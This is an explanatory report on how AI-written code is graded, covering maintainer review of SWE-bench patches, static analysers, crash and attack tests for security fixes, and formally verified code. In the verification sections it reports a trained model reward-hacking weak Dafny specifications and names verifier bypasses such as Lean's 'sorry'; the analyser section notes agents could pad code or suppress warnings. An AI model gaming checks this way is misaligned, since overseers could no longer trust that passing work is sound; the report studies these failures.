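METR's *Research Update* (2025) made a smaller version of this comparison seven months earlier. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large projects, the JavaScript library stdlib-js and the Python testing library hypothesis. The issues had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the human contributors' tests in 38% of its runs, though with so few tasks the margin of error was 19 percentage points either way.

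METR's staff then reviewed one run on each of 15 tasks and found none that a project could merge as it stood. Four of the 15 runs had passed all the tests.

| Fault | Runs that failed the tests | Runs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests written | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
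| Formatting, linting or type errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

Runs that passed the tests tended to have a working core function. Passing made little difference to the other faults, which were common in both passing and failing runs. Four passing runs are too few to establish this pattern, but it is what one would expect if the tests don't check documentation or style. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

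The pilot's zero out of 15 and the March study's 39% measure different things. The pilot's reviewers were not maintainers of the projects and knew that an agent had written the code. They compared the agent's patches with the original human ones but did not grade the human ones, so the pilot has no baseline for human work. The human fixes for the pilot's tasks averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the March study. The pilot also penalised agents for writing too few tests, which was the most common fault it found among passing runs, whereas maintainers in the March study were told to ignore this.

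### Which refusals a better test could have prevented

In the March study, the maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing a patch: it broke other code, it failed at its core function, or its quality was too low.

Broken code elsewhere in the project is the easiest of these to test for, because the necessary tests often exist already. SWE-bench runs only some of each project's tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews an earlier audit, PatchDiff, which ran all the developers' tests on 877 patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified and exposed 68 of them (8%) as faulty. METR's maintainers could not run any tests, so when they refused a patch for breaking other code, they relied on reading it. A full test run could have confirmed some of these refusals and overturned others.

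A core functionality failure means that the patch doesn't fix the issue or has bugs. A test can catch this if somebody thinks of an input that exposes the fault and knows the correct output. PatchDiff searched for such inputs by automatically generating new ones and comparing each patch's behaviour with the gold patch's. It flagged 260 of the 877 patches, including 215 that the full set of developers' tests had not caught. People inspected 77 of the flagged patches and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

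In one of the pilot's tasks, the agent had to write a function that applies a given operation to every element of an array. Its version returned the array and skipped empty slots, while the human version returned nothing and did not skip them. The instructions didn't specify either point, and METR's reviewer couldn't tell which behaviour was right. Someone would have to decide that before anyone could write a fair test for it.

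Code quality is even harder to test. Another pilot task asked for a function that cuts text by visible characters, so that an emoji counts as one. The agent's function passed all 26 of the human contributor's tests, and METR judged it functionally identical to the human one. But it was longer, because it checked its inputs unnecessarily and did its own counting instead of using the project's existing function. Tests of the function's output can't detect these problems because the output is correct.

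Tests can catch some quality faults if somebody anticipates them. *Needle in the Repo* (2026) sets tasks that an agent can solve either with a quick shortcut or in a way that is easier to maintain, and adds a check that detects the shortcut. Of 483 results, 13.3% passed the functional tests but failed this check. The check was possible because each task was designed around a known shortcut, whereas a maintainer reviewing an ordinary patch has to notice whatever is wrong.

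General-purpose analysers don't need a check for each task, but their results can differ sharply from maintainers' decisions. Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026), in *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, ran the static analyser CodeQL on patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. By its count of warnings, between 5.3% and 14.8% of each model's patches left the code worse, compared with 50.5% of the gold patches, which are the human patches that projects had merged. Using this count in place of maintainers' judgment would therefore mark down the human patches far more often than the AI ones. The rates were closer with CodeScene, a tool that scores how easy code is to maintain, at 19.6% for the gold patches and 15.8% to 26.3% for the models.

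Running the full test suite would have caught some of the breakages, and new tests would have caught some of the functional failures. Most of the quality problems still require a human or a model to read the code. FrontierCode is one attempt to automate that part of the maintainer's review.

The relative frequency of the three reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more mergeable patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without working properly. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, while GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. Better tests would therefore have narrowed the gap more for some models than for others.

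### Missing checks, single attempts and subjective reviewers

Open-source projects normally run tests and linters automatically on every proposed change. METR could not keep these checks running on old versions of the projects, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader and asked for reviews without the checks. In ordinary work, an agent would see linter warnings and could fix the problems before a maintainer looked at the patch. But the missing checks might also have exposed faults that the maintainers overlooked.

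The agents also had only one attempt. A human contributor usually gets comments from a maintainer and revises the patch, and the gold patches are the result of this process. Comparing the 39% and 68% acceptance rates therefore means comparing agents' first drafts with people's finished work. METR says it is not claiming a limit on what the models can do, and it thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems.

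Merge rates on GitHub, where people can choose an agent's tasks and ask for revisions, are often higher. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) counted 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents and found that projects merged 83% of those from OpenAI's Codex and 43% of those from GitHub's Copilot, with the other three in between. These figures don't contradict METR's, because the tasks and the projects' standards were different. They are also a poor measure of code quality. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 attempted fixes and found that some went unmerged because of timing or the project's workflow, whereas METR's maintainers judged only the patch.

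Human judgment of patches is noisy in other studies too. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers judging each. All five agreed on only 118 patches, or 62%. METR's 68% looks unremarkable beside that, and it is a reason to distrust any single maintainer's verdict on a single patch. Averaging over many patches is safer, but it doesn't correct for a reviewer who is consistently strict. The normalised gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, the effect of the project can't be separated from that of the reviewer.

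The blinding may also have been imperfect. Maintainers could have recognised the gold patches, which are part of the projects' current code, and AI-written code often has a recognisable style. If recognising patches made maintainers more lenient towards human ones or harsher on the models', the gap METR measured is too wide. METR did rule out another possible bias, that maintainers became stricter or more lenient as they reviewed several models' patches for the same issue.

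### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Merge rates seemed to improve more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the evidence is weak. The standard error was 5.5 points, and when METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

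A blog post, Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, went further and argued that merge rates had not risen since early 2025, though they might have stepped up towards the end of 2024. It fitted several lines to METR's five merge rates, predicting each model's rate from the other four. A flat line predicted best, with an error score of 0.0100, against 0.0117 for a single step and 0.0129 for a steady rise. The post concluded that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. Five data points cannot support that conclusion, particularly when they come from two companies and from models of different sizes. The merge rate also doesn't rise when patches that used to fail the tests now fail only on style.

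METR also expressed the gap as a time horizon, meaning the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was about 50 minutes by the tests and 8 minutes by the maintainers' verdicts. These estimates are unstable because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length. Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, argued that a gap of this size may not last because AI capabilities double every three to six months, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. At that rate, going from 8 minutes to 50 would take between eight and sixteen months. This assumes that performance by the maintainers' standard grows as fast as performance on tests, and METR's data are too noisy to show whether it does.

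Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, came out in September 2025, and the study does not appear to have been repeated with any 2026 model. Neither METR's research notes up to 30 November 2026 nor its main research posts up to 20 November include a repeat. The share of a current model's passing patches that maintainers would refuse is therefore unknown, and METR's percentages should not be applied to today's agents.

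The closest comparison involving a 2026 model is Sun and colleagues' study of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 71 tasks that both had solved. Opus 4.6's patches were smaller, with a median of three changed lines against six for Sonnet 4, but CodeQL reported the same number of warnings for both models on 66 of the tasks. Given how CodeQL treats gold patches, these counts are weak evidence of what a maintainer would accept.

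Some indirect evidence suggests that agents have become more useful. In July 2025 METR reported that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025, and it later offered both of its review studies as a partial explanation for the slowdown. By February 2026 METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier. It could not measure by how much, partly because a growing number of developers declined to join a study that would require them to work without AI.

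## Security flaws: what static analysis and crash tests catch

Ordinary tests rarely cover security, because attackers look for inputs that the programmer didn't think to test. A program can do everything its users ask and still let a stranger read their data. To grade the security of an AI's code, developers can scan it with a static analyser, attack the running program, or ask an expert to read the code. When the AI's task is to repair a flaw, they often check only that an input that used to crash the program no longer does.

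### How a static analyser works

An analyser first parses the program, which means converting its text into a tree. For the line `price = base + tax`, the top of the tree is an assignment. It branches into the name `price` and an addition, which branches into `base` and `tax`. The simplest analysers search this tree for patterns listed in their rules, such as a password written directly into the code.

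A type checker works up the same tree, using the types of smaller parts to work out the types of larger ones. If `base` is a number and `tax` is text, the addition makes no sense, so the checker reports an error.

Many security flaws involve lines that are far apart and look harmless on their own. Suppose a shop's website builds a database command from whatever a customer types into the search box. A malicious customer could type text that the database would run as part of the command. To find such flaws, an analyser treats the search box as an untrusted source and the database command as a dangerous operation, called a sink. It follows the text through assignments and function calls, and warns if the text can reach the sink without passing through a function known to make it safe. To do this, the analyser CodeQL turns the code into a database that includes a map of how data flows, as *Security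 of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes, and has a separate query for each kind of flaw.

### Why analysers miss flaws and raise false alarms

Suppose a program runs the dangerous command only if some condition holds. The program is safe if the condition can never hold, but by Rice's theorem no analyser can determine this for every program. When an analyser can't determine it, it can either give a warning, which will flag some safe programs, or give no warning and miss some flaws.

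According to *ZeroFalse* (2025), most security analysers err on the side of warning and often assume that a program can take any path through its code. In one example, a program puts a user's text into a list but sends only harmless text from the list to a database. CodeQL raises a false alarm because it detects that the user's text enters the list and that an item from the list reaches the database, but doesn't determine which item.

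Researchers measure these errors using precision, the share of warnings that are right, and recall, the share of real flaws that the analyser finds. On known vulnerabilities, *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) measured an average precision of 0.57 and recall of 0.19 for the analyser SonarQube, and 0.63 and 0.28 for CodeQL. Both tools missed most of the flaws even though many of their warnings were wrong. Being cautious about paths doesn't help an analyser find a flaw that no rule describes, or one that depends on a source of untrusted data it doesn't recognise.

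### Counting metrics

Some analysers also measure how complicated code is. The best-known measure is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976. It treats a function as a diagram with a box for each step and an arrow for each possible move between steps:

complexity = arrows − boxes + 2.

(For several separate functions at once, the 2 becomes twice the number of functions.) Take a function that sets an entrance fee:

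```
def fee(age, member):
    price = 10
    if member: price = 5
    if age < 18: price = 0
    return price
```

The first box sets the price to 10 and checks whether the visitor is a member. The other four respectively set the price to 5, check age, set the price to 0, and return the result. Six arrows connect the five boxes, so the complexity is 6 − 5 + 2 = 3. Counting the two-way decisions and adding one gives the same answer.

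High complexity is a reasonable warning sign, since code with many branches needs many tests. But it is easy to lower the number without improving the code. The following line can replace the whole body of the function:

```
    return [10, 5, 0, 0][2 * (age < 18) + member]
```

It returns the same fees and has no branches, so its complexity is 1, but most people would find it harder to read. Moving each `if` into its own function would also lower the highest complexity of any one function, from 3 to 2, but a reader would then have three functions to follow instead of one.

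### What SonarQube's warnings show about AI-written code

Which model looks best can also depend on the metric. In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) had five models write Java programs for 4,442 tasks and scanned the programs with about 550 SonarQube rules. All three work for Sonar, which makes SonarQube.

| Model | Tests passed | SonarQube issues | Issues per "passing task" | Issues per 1,000 lines |
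|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.0% | 7,225 | 2.11 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 6,576 | 2.04 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 5,476 | 1.77 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.5% | 5,159 | 1.89 | 26.2 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 60.4% | 3,903 | 1.45 | 32.5 |

Sabra and colleagues conclude that a model's pass rate has no direct correlation with the quality of its code, but their figures suggest that the relationship depends on how issues are counted. Models that pass more tests tend to have more issues per passing task but fewer per 1,000 lines of code. Ranking the models from fewest to most issues per 1,000 lines gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest pass rate. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about three times as much code as OpenCoder-8B, so it has more issues in total but fewer per line.

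The figure per passing task is also misleading. Sabra and colleagues interpret it as an average of 1.45 issues per task that OpenCoder-8B completed successfully. But they divided the issues in all 4,442 programs, including those that failed, by the estimated number that passed. They also had tests for only two of their three sources of tasks. The study shows that SonarQube flagged issues in every model's code, but it doesn't measure how many flaws remain in the programs that work.

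Only about 2% of the issues were vulnerabilities, or between 67 and 141 per model, though SonarQube put more than half of those in its most severe class. Between 90% and 93% were "code smells", signs that code will be hard to maintain, such as unused variables. None of the study's three stages included people checking whether the warnings were right.

Warnings can still be a useful sign of quality. *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (2026) cites research in which programs with more analyser warnings tended to have more real problems when they ran. That relationship may not hold if an agent edits its code until the warnings stop. The agent could pad a program with harmless lines to lower its issues per 1,000 lines, or add a comment that makes the analyser ignore a line, which many analysers allow. Warning counts can also penalise good code, as CodeQL's did for half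 of the human patches that projects had merged.

### Attacking programs that pass their tests

Attacking a program is a more direct way to grade its security. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on writing the server side of web applications, with 392 tasks made by combining 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks. The researchers first tested whether each program worked correctly. They then ran attacks that security experts had designed for that application, and checked its database for sensitive data stored without protection.

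About half of the programs that passed the functional tests were open to at least one attack. OpenAI's o1 passed the functional tests on about 60% of tasks, but no model wrote a program that was both correct and secure on more than about 35%. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages don't show how current models perform. The more lasting result is that passing the functional tests was little evidence that a program was secure. In *SecureVibeBench* (2026), where agents change large C and C++ projects, the best agent produced correct and secure code on 23.8% of 105 tasks.

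A successful attack proves that a program is insecure, unlike an analyser's warning. But a program that survives may still have a flaw that nobody wrote an attack for, so BaxBench's 35% is an upper limit on the share of secure programs. Vero and colleagues acknowledge that static analysis can consider every path through a program, while their attacks may miss some. They decided against analysers because these raise false alarms and miss real flaws, and because an analyser must support each language and framework separately.

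*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), by a different team, used BaxBench to test the analysers themselves, comparing their warnings with the results of the attacks. The analyser Semgrep flagged only 32.4% of the DeepSeek-V4.1-flash applications that the attacks had broken. Across the study's benchmarks, a flagged program was barely more likely to be insecure than one picked at random. The one modest exception was DeepSeek's model, for which 75% of flagged programs were insecure, compared with 62% expected by chance. Some of the apparent false alarms on BaxBench may have been real flaws that the attacks missed.

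The same study found much higher recall, between 80% and 94%, on the RiskyPy benchmark. RiskyPy uses tasks whose solutions analysers tend to flag, so high recall was likely, and a model judge decided which programs were insecure. An analyser's recall is therefore hard to interpret unless you know how the test programs were chosen.

Analysers also disagree with each other, so a count of flaws in AI-written code depends heavily on which one is used. *PurpCode* (2025) ran two analysers on the same AI-written code and compared their findings with a list of the 25 most dangerous kinds of software weakness. Amazon's CodeGuru reported 11 of the 25 and CodeQL reported 4. The researchers checked the most common findings by hand and found false alarms among CodeQL's.

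### Patches that stop the crash and leave its cause

Security flaw reports often include a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the flaw. Benchmark makers can easily grade a repair by running the patched program on that input and checking whether it still crashes. But a patch can pass this test by blocking the route to the crash without fixing the underlying mistake.

A bug in the programming language PHP shows that a patch can stop a crash and still be wrong. PHP's `range` function produces a list of evenly spaced values. PHP gives each type of data a number, and the function added the numbers for its two arguments to decide whether both were text. Some other pairs reach the same total, so the function treated them as text and crashed. PHP's developers replaced the sum with a check of each type. A patch written by an AI system instead raised an error if either argument wasn't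 text. Both patches stopped the crash and passed PHP's existing tests. But the AI's patch rejected a decimal paired with a number written as text, which PHP is supposed to accept. Only a test the developers had added with their own fix revealed the problem.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured how often this happens. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. After an agent wrote a patch, they rebuilt the program and ran the triggering input ten times, because some bugs crash the program only occasionally. They then ran the project's existing tests, followed by the new tests from the developers' own fix.

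| Model | Stops the crash | Passes existing tests | Passes developers' new tests | Crash-stopping patches that fail the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

Opus 4.7's patches passed the crash test for nearly every bug in the benchmark, but they failed the developers' new tests for about four bugs in ten. Nearly all the patches also passed the existing tests, so those tests caught few of the failures.

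The crash test was also easier to pass when the agent could see it. When Le and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4 the short program that triggered each of the 62 Go bugs, the share of patches that stopped the crash rose from 69.4% to 95.2%. The share that passed the developers' new tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%.

These results rely on tests written for one particular fix, the same practice that led SWE-bench to reject correct code. Le and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tests may be too narrow, so the 32.7% may include some good patches. *cve bench* (2026), a personal project with 20 vulnerabilities, found that five of its tests rejected valid fixes, and correcting them raised each model's score by three to seven percentage points. The test in the PHP case, however, checked behavior that users of `range` rely on, so the rejection was fair.

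Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, found a similar gap across 209 vulnerabilities and three repair systems. More than 40% of the patches that passed the basic tests failed the developers' new tests. Of the patches that passed all the tests, over 70% were equivalent to the developers' own. The rest had other problems, such as slow performance. The two studies share two authors and the PHP example, so they are not fully independent.

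### Testing a patch with many attacks

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) depends less on the developers' tests. It used fuzzing, which generates large numbers of inputs automatically, to find variants of each input that triggers a vulnerability. For a typical vulnerability, this gave more than 30 extra inputs that crashed the unpatched program. A patch had to stop all these crashes, give the same output as a carefully checked reference patch on harmless inputs, and pass the project's tests.

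On 213 tasks, the three best agents stopped the original crash more than 97% of the time. Between 76% and 82% of their patches also passed the variants, and between 57% and 59% passed every check. Averaged over all 11 agents, grading by the original crash alone inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83. Shen and colleagues chose vulnerabilities whose cause lay outside the functions named in the crash report, so the gap would probably be smaller for a random sample.

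One of their examples, from an earlier benchmark, is a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. When a program passes 15 or more arguments to a function, mruby's compiler should pack them into a single list. In one unusual case, a wrong limit made the compiler leave 15 arguments unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the program still expected a list, so it read the wrong area of memory and crashed. The developers corrected the limit in the compiler, while the agent added a check where the crash happened. The agent's patch stopped the reported crash, but similar operations elsewhere could still read the wrong memory. If the first argument was itself a list, the program carried on with the wrong arguments and gave no sign of failure.

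### 1Password's test of six serious flaws

The password-manager company 1Password tested harder repairs in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). It chose six flaws in widely used software, including Chrome and the Linux kernel. Fixing each flaw required changes in several places. The flaws had become public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each made 540 attempts per flaw. The prompts varied, and some contained wrong information about the cause or the fix.

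1Password analysed 6,080 attempts by models to fix security flaws, after excluding 400 in which a model seemed to look up the official patch. Of those analysed, 26.0% fixed the flaw cleanly. Another 20.1% fixed it but wrongly changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid inputs. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or did both. Correct guidance raised the share of clean fixes to 31%, and incorrect guidance lowered it to 15%.

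More than a third of the successful fixes were also fragile. One flaw, in the Spring AI toolkit, let users' text reach a component that could run it as code. Both models often filtered out certain characters before the text got there, which stopped the known attack but might not stop a different one. A sound fix would have replaced the component with a restricted version. 1Password reports on the web page of its research team, *Off-by-1 Labs*, that 17% of patches fix the flaw robustly.

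All these percentages depend on model judges. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet explain in the full paper, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, that each model graded its own patches and the other model's, and that the published figures average the two sets of grades. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, highlights results from later in the paper. The automated grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux flaw, 248 of 783 patches contained a known error, and the judges caught it in 24 of those. The judges' instructions treated the kernel maintainers' first fix as correct, but that fix contained the same error.

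The judges' known mistakes on the Linux flaw made the patches look better than they were, though the judges may also have rejected good patches elsewhere. The study does not compare the AI repairs with human programmers' work, but the kernel maintainers' mistake suggests that people would not have scored 100%. 1Password chose unusually complex flaws, included misleading prompts, and counted every attempt separately, so 26% is not a general success rate for AI repairs. In *CWE-bench* (2026), where agents must find a vulnerability as well as repair it, the best agent succeeded on 79% of tasks within four attempts.

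### Four verdicts on one patch

Graders can reach very different verdicts on the same code, as the mruby patch shows. Nobody has reported running a scanner on the patch, so the first row is an inference from how scanners work.

| Grader | Likely verdict on the agent's mruby patch | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | No warning, before or after the patch | A wrong limit inside a compiler breaks no general rule |
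| Crash test | Accept | The reported input no longer crashes the program |
| Wider attack test | Reject, if it tries similar operations | Other parts of mruby can still read the wrong memory |
| Expert reviewer | Reject | The mistake in the compiler is still there |

A scanner could do better on the Spring AI patches. Users' text still reaches the dangerous component after the filter, and an analyser that tracks data flow might still flag this even though the known attack now fails. It would not flag it if its rules treated the filter as making the text safe. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026) notes that scanners can't detect what a program does when it runs, and that attack tools cover only the parts of a program they can reach.

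A crash or a successful attack is therefore a good reason to reject a patch, but surviving one known attack is weak evidence that the patch is correct. Testing more attacks helps, but it doesn't replace reading the patch carefully. Shen and colleagues cite a study of two repair systems in which 16% to 38% of the patches that passed every automatic check were still wrong.

Expert reviewers miss errors too. The kernel maintainers missed one in their Linux fix and corrected it in the next change. 1Password's researchers could then find the same error in all 248 patches by comparing them with the corrected version, without using a model as a judge.

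## Formally verified programs: proofs that depend on their specifications

Formal verification covers every allowed input, unlike tests and attacks, so it is the strongest deterministic check for code. Its weak point is the specification, which a person or a model has to write.

### How a proof works

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. This Dafny program adds the whole numbers from 1 to n:

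```
method Sum(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures 2 * s == n * (n + 1)
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant 2 * s == i * (i + 1)
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which requires n to be non-negative. The `ensures` line is the postcondition, which states what must be true of the result. Here the postcondition is the school formula for the sum, n(n + 1)/2, with both sides doubled to avoid a division. These two lines make up the specification, or contract.

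The rest is an ordinary loop, apart from the two `invariant` lines. The loop may run any number of times, so Dafny can't check each pass separately. A loop invariant is a statement that holds before the loop starts and after every pass. Here the invariants are that i stays between 0 and n and that s is the sum of the numbers up to i. Dafny turns the program into logical conditions.

| Condition | Assumptions | What must follow |
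|---|---|---|
| The invariants hold at the start | n ≥ 0, i = 0, s = 0 | 0 ≤ i ≤ n and 2s = i(i + 1) |
| Each pass preserves them | 0 ≤ i < n, 2s = i(i + 1) | 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n and 2(s + i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2) |
| They give the right result at the end | 0 ≤ i ≤ n, 2s = i(i + 1), i ≥ n | 2s = n(n + 1) |
| The loop stops | 0 ≤ i < n | n − i gets smaller with each pass and never falls below 0 |

Each iteration preserves the invariant 2s = i(i + 1). Twice the new total is 2s + 2(i + 1), and replacing 2s with i(i + 1) gives (i + 1)(i + 2), as required. When the loop ends, i is both at most n and at least n, so it equals n and the postcondition follows.

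Dafny hands these conditions to a solver, which searches for values that satisfy the assumptions but break the conclusion. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the program is correct for every n from zero upwards.

A proof can fail even when the program is correct. Without the invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ n, the solver could assume only that i is at least n when the loop ends. That isn't enough to derive the result, so Dafny would reject the program. Whoever writes the program must supply strong enough invariants, which is often the hardest part of the work.

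### Solvers and proof checkers

Verus applies the same method to programs in Rust, which programmers use for operating systems and other low-level software. Verus proofs are harder partly because Rust's integers have a fixed size, while Dafny's `int` has no upper limit. The sum from 1 to n does not fit in a 32-bit unsigned integer when n exceeds 92,681, so Verus would reject a direct translation of the program above without a precondition limiting n.

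Lean is used by both mathematicians and programmers. The user writes a proof as a series of commands called tactics. One tactic might start a proof by induction, and another might simplify an equation. Lean expands the tactics into a complete proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. A faulty tactic can't get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel would reject the resulting proof. A Dafny user has to trust the solver and the software that translates programs into logic, which are much larger than Lean's kernel.

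In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) explains that solvers make proofs faster to write but limit what the proofs can express. Verification has been laborious with or without solvers, and in published projects the proof is often three to ten times as long as the code. Developers have therefore reserved verification for critical components such as operating-system kernels and cryptography. If models could write the proofs, it might become practical for much more software.

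### How often models succeed

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) presents 12,504 formal specifications in the three languages. "Vericoding" means writing both a program and a proof that the program meets a given formal specification. Nine models each had five attempts on most tasks and received the verifier's error messages after each failure.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
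|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The abstract reports the figures in the last column, which are higher than a user of any one model could have expected. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Lean came last mainly because the models' Lean training had been on mathematics rather than programs. The mix of tasks also lowered Lean's success rate. About a quarter of the Lean tasks used a new notation, and the models together solved only 7.6% of those, compared with about 33% of the other Lean tasks.

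A model can also try to get around the verifier. Lean accepts a statement with only a warning if `sorry` replaces its proof, and `assume(false)` has a similar effect in Verus. The benchmark's scripts rejected answers that used these tricks and stopped models from editing the specifications. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of accepted answers by hand, they found no other cheating.

These percentages are more than a year old, and later results can't directly update the table because they come from different tasks. In May 2026, Tan used a pilot set from the same benchmark to test a system that breaks Lean proofs into smaller goals. It solved 69.2% of the tasks, compared with 46.2% for simple repeated repair with the same underlying model. *AxDafny* (June 2026) reports that an agent writing Dafny programs produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming-contest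 problems. The table's Lean figure is probably the most out of date, since by November 2026 an AI system had written a complete Lean proof of a conjecture open since 2008.

### Specifications that ask for too little

Suppose somebody asks for a program that sorts a list and specifies that the output must be in increasing order. This Dafny program meets the specification:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
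  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

A formally verified program can still be useless if its specification leaves out a requirement. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give the example of a sorting function that ignores its input and returns an empty list. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, this function can be proved correct, because an empty list contains no two elements in the wrong order.

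The repair is easy to get wrong. Requiring the output to have the same length as the input rules out the empty list but allows a list of zeros. Also requiring the same values still allows a program to turn 3, 3, 5 into 3, 5, 5. A correct specification must require each value to occur equally often in both lists, which Dafny writes as `multiset(r) == multiset(a)`.

Some specifications are vacuous, meaning that every program satisfies them. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. The precondition may be impossible to satisfy, as with `n > 0 && n < 0`, so there is nothing to prove, or the postcondition may always be true, as with `s == s`, so any result satisfies it.

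A specification can also be too strict. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu et al., 2026) illustrates both kinds of mistake with a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, or returns −1 if the number is missing. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the first 20 is at position 1, counting from zero. A specification that requires only that the returned position contain a 20 would wrongly accept 3. One that does not allow −1 would reject correct programs. A third mistake is a precondition that requires each number to be larger than the one before. The proof would then not cover lists with repeated numbers, and the program could fail on all of them.

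A specification that is too weak causes false positives, and one that demands too much causes false negatives, even though the verifier makes no error. Of the solved tasks that Bursuc and colleagues inspected by hand, about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had been poorly translated from their source.

### Training a model against a verifier

Weak specifications do more damage when a model trains on them. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to write Dafny programs for tasks from the vericoding benchmark. The model earned a full reward when its program verified and a smaller one when the program compiled but didn't verify. On tasks held back from training, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Because that average includes partial credit, it isn't the share of programs that verified.

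Tan then read the model's answers to five of these tasks and found that many were very short. One task, about packing cowbells into boxes, had a specification that required only `result >= 0`, and the model returned 0. Another asked for the area of a farm after some land had been taken away. Its specification contained a helper function that calculated the answer, and the model simply called it.

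The model didn't write these specifications and couldn't change them. It learned to exploit weaknesses already in its tasks, a form of reward hacking. Tan concludes that the verifier worked as intended and the specifications were at fault. Some of the 82% success in Dafny probably came from tasks like these too, since they belong to the same benchmark.

To remove such tasks, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each one for difficulty, for how faithfully its specification matched the request, and for how much of the solution it gave away. Of the 677 tasks from the original source, 196 passed. The model trained on a filtered set drawn from the whole benchmark reached a reward of only 0.247 before falling to 0.097. The filter removed trivial tasks as well as faulty ones, so the lower reward partly reflects harder problems. Five tasks are also too few to show how much of the original gain came from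 exploiting specifications.

A larger model, which could make up to four attempts and saw the verifier's error messages between them, did better on the filtered tasks. It solved 5.4% of them before training and 31.1% afterwards. The abstract reports an improvement from 9.7% to 31.1%, but 9.7% was the smaller model's final average reward with a single attempt.

Tan's remedy has another model first judge which specifications are worth proving anything about. The deterministic verifier still sets the reward.

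### Testing a specification

Specifications can be tested much like programs. Agarwal and colleagues asked models to write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Each specification had to accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Many of the tests came from "hacks", inputs that contestants design to break each other's programs. When a hack succeeds, the broken program's output is a realistic wrong answer that a good specification should reject. A Verus specification is a logical statement and doesn't normally run, so the researchers extended Verus to turn specifications into executable code.

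Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex and 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Without the tests that a specification should reject, GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6%, because many of its specifications accepted every valid example but also accepted at least one invalid one.

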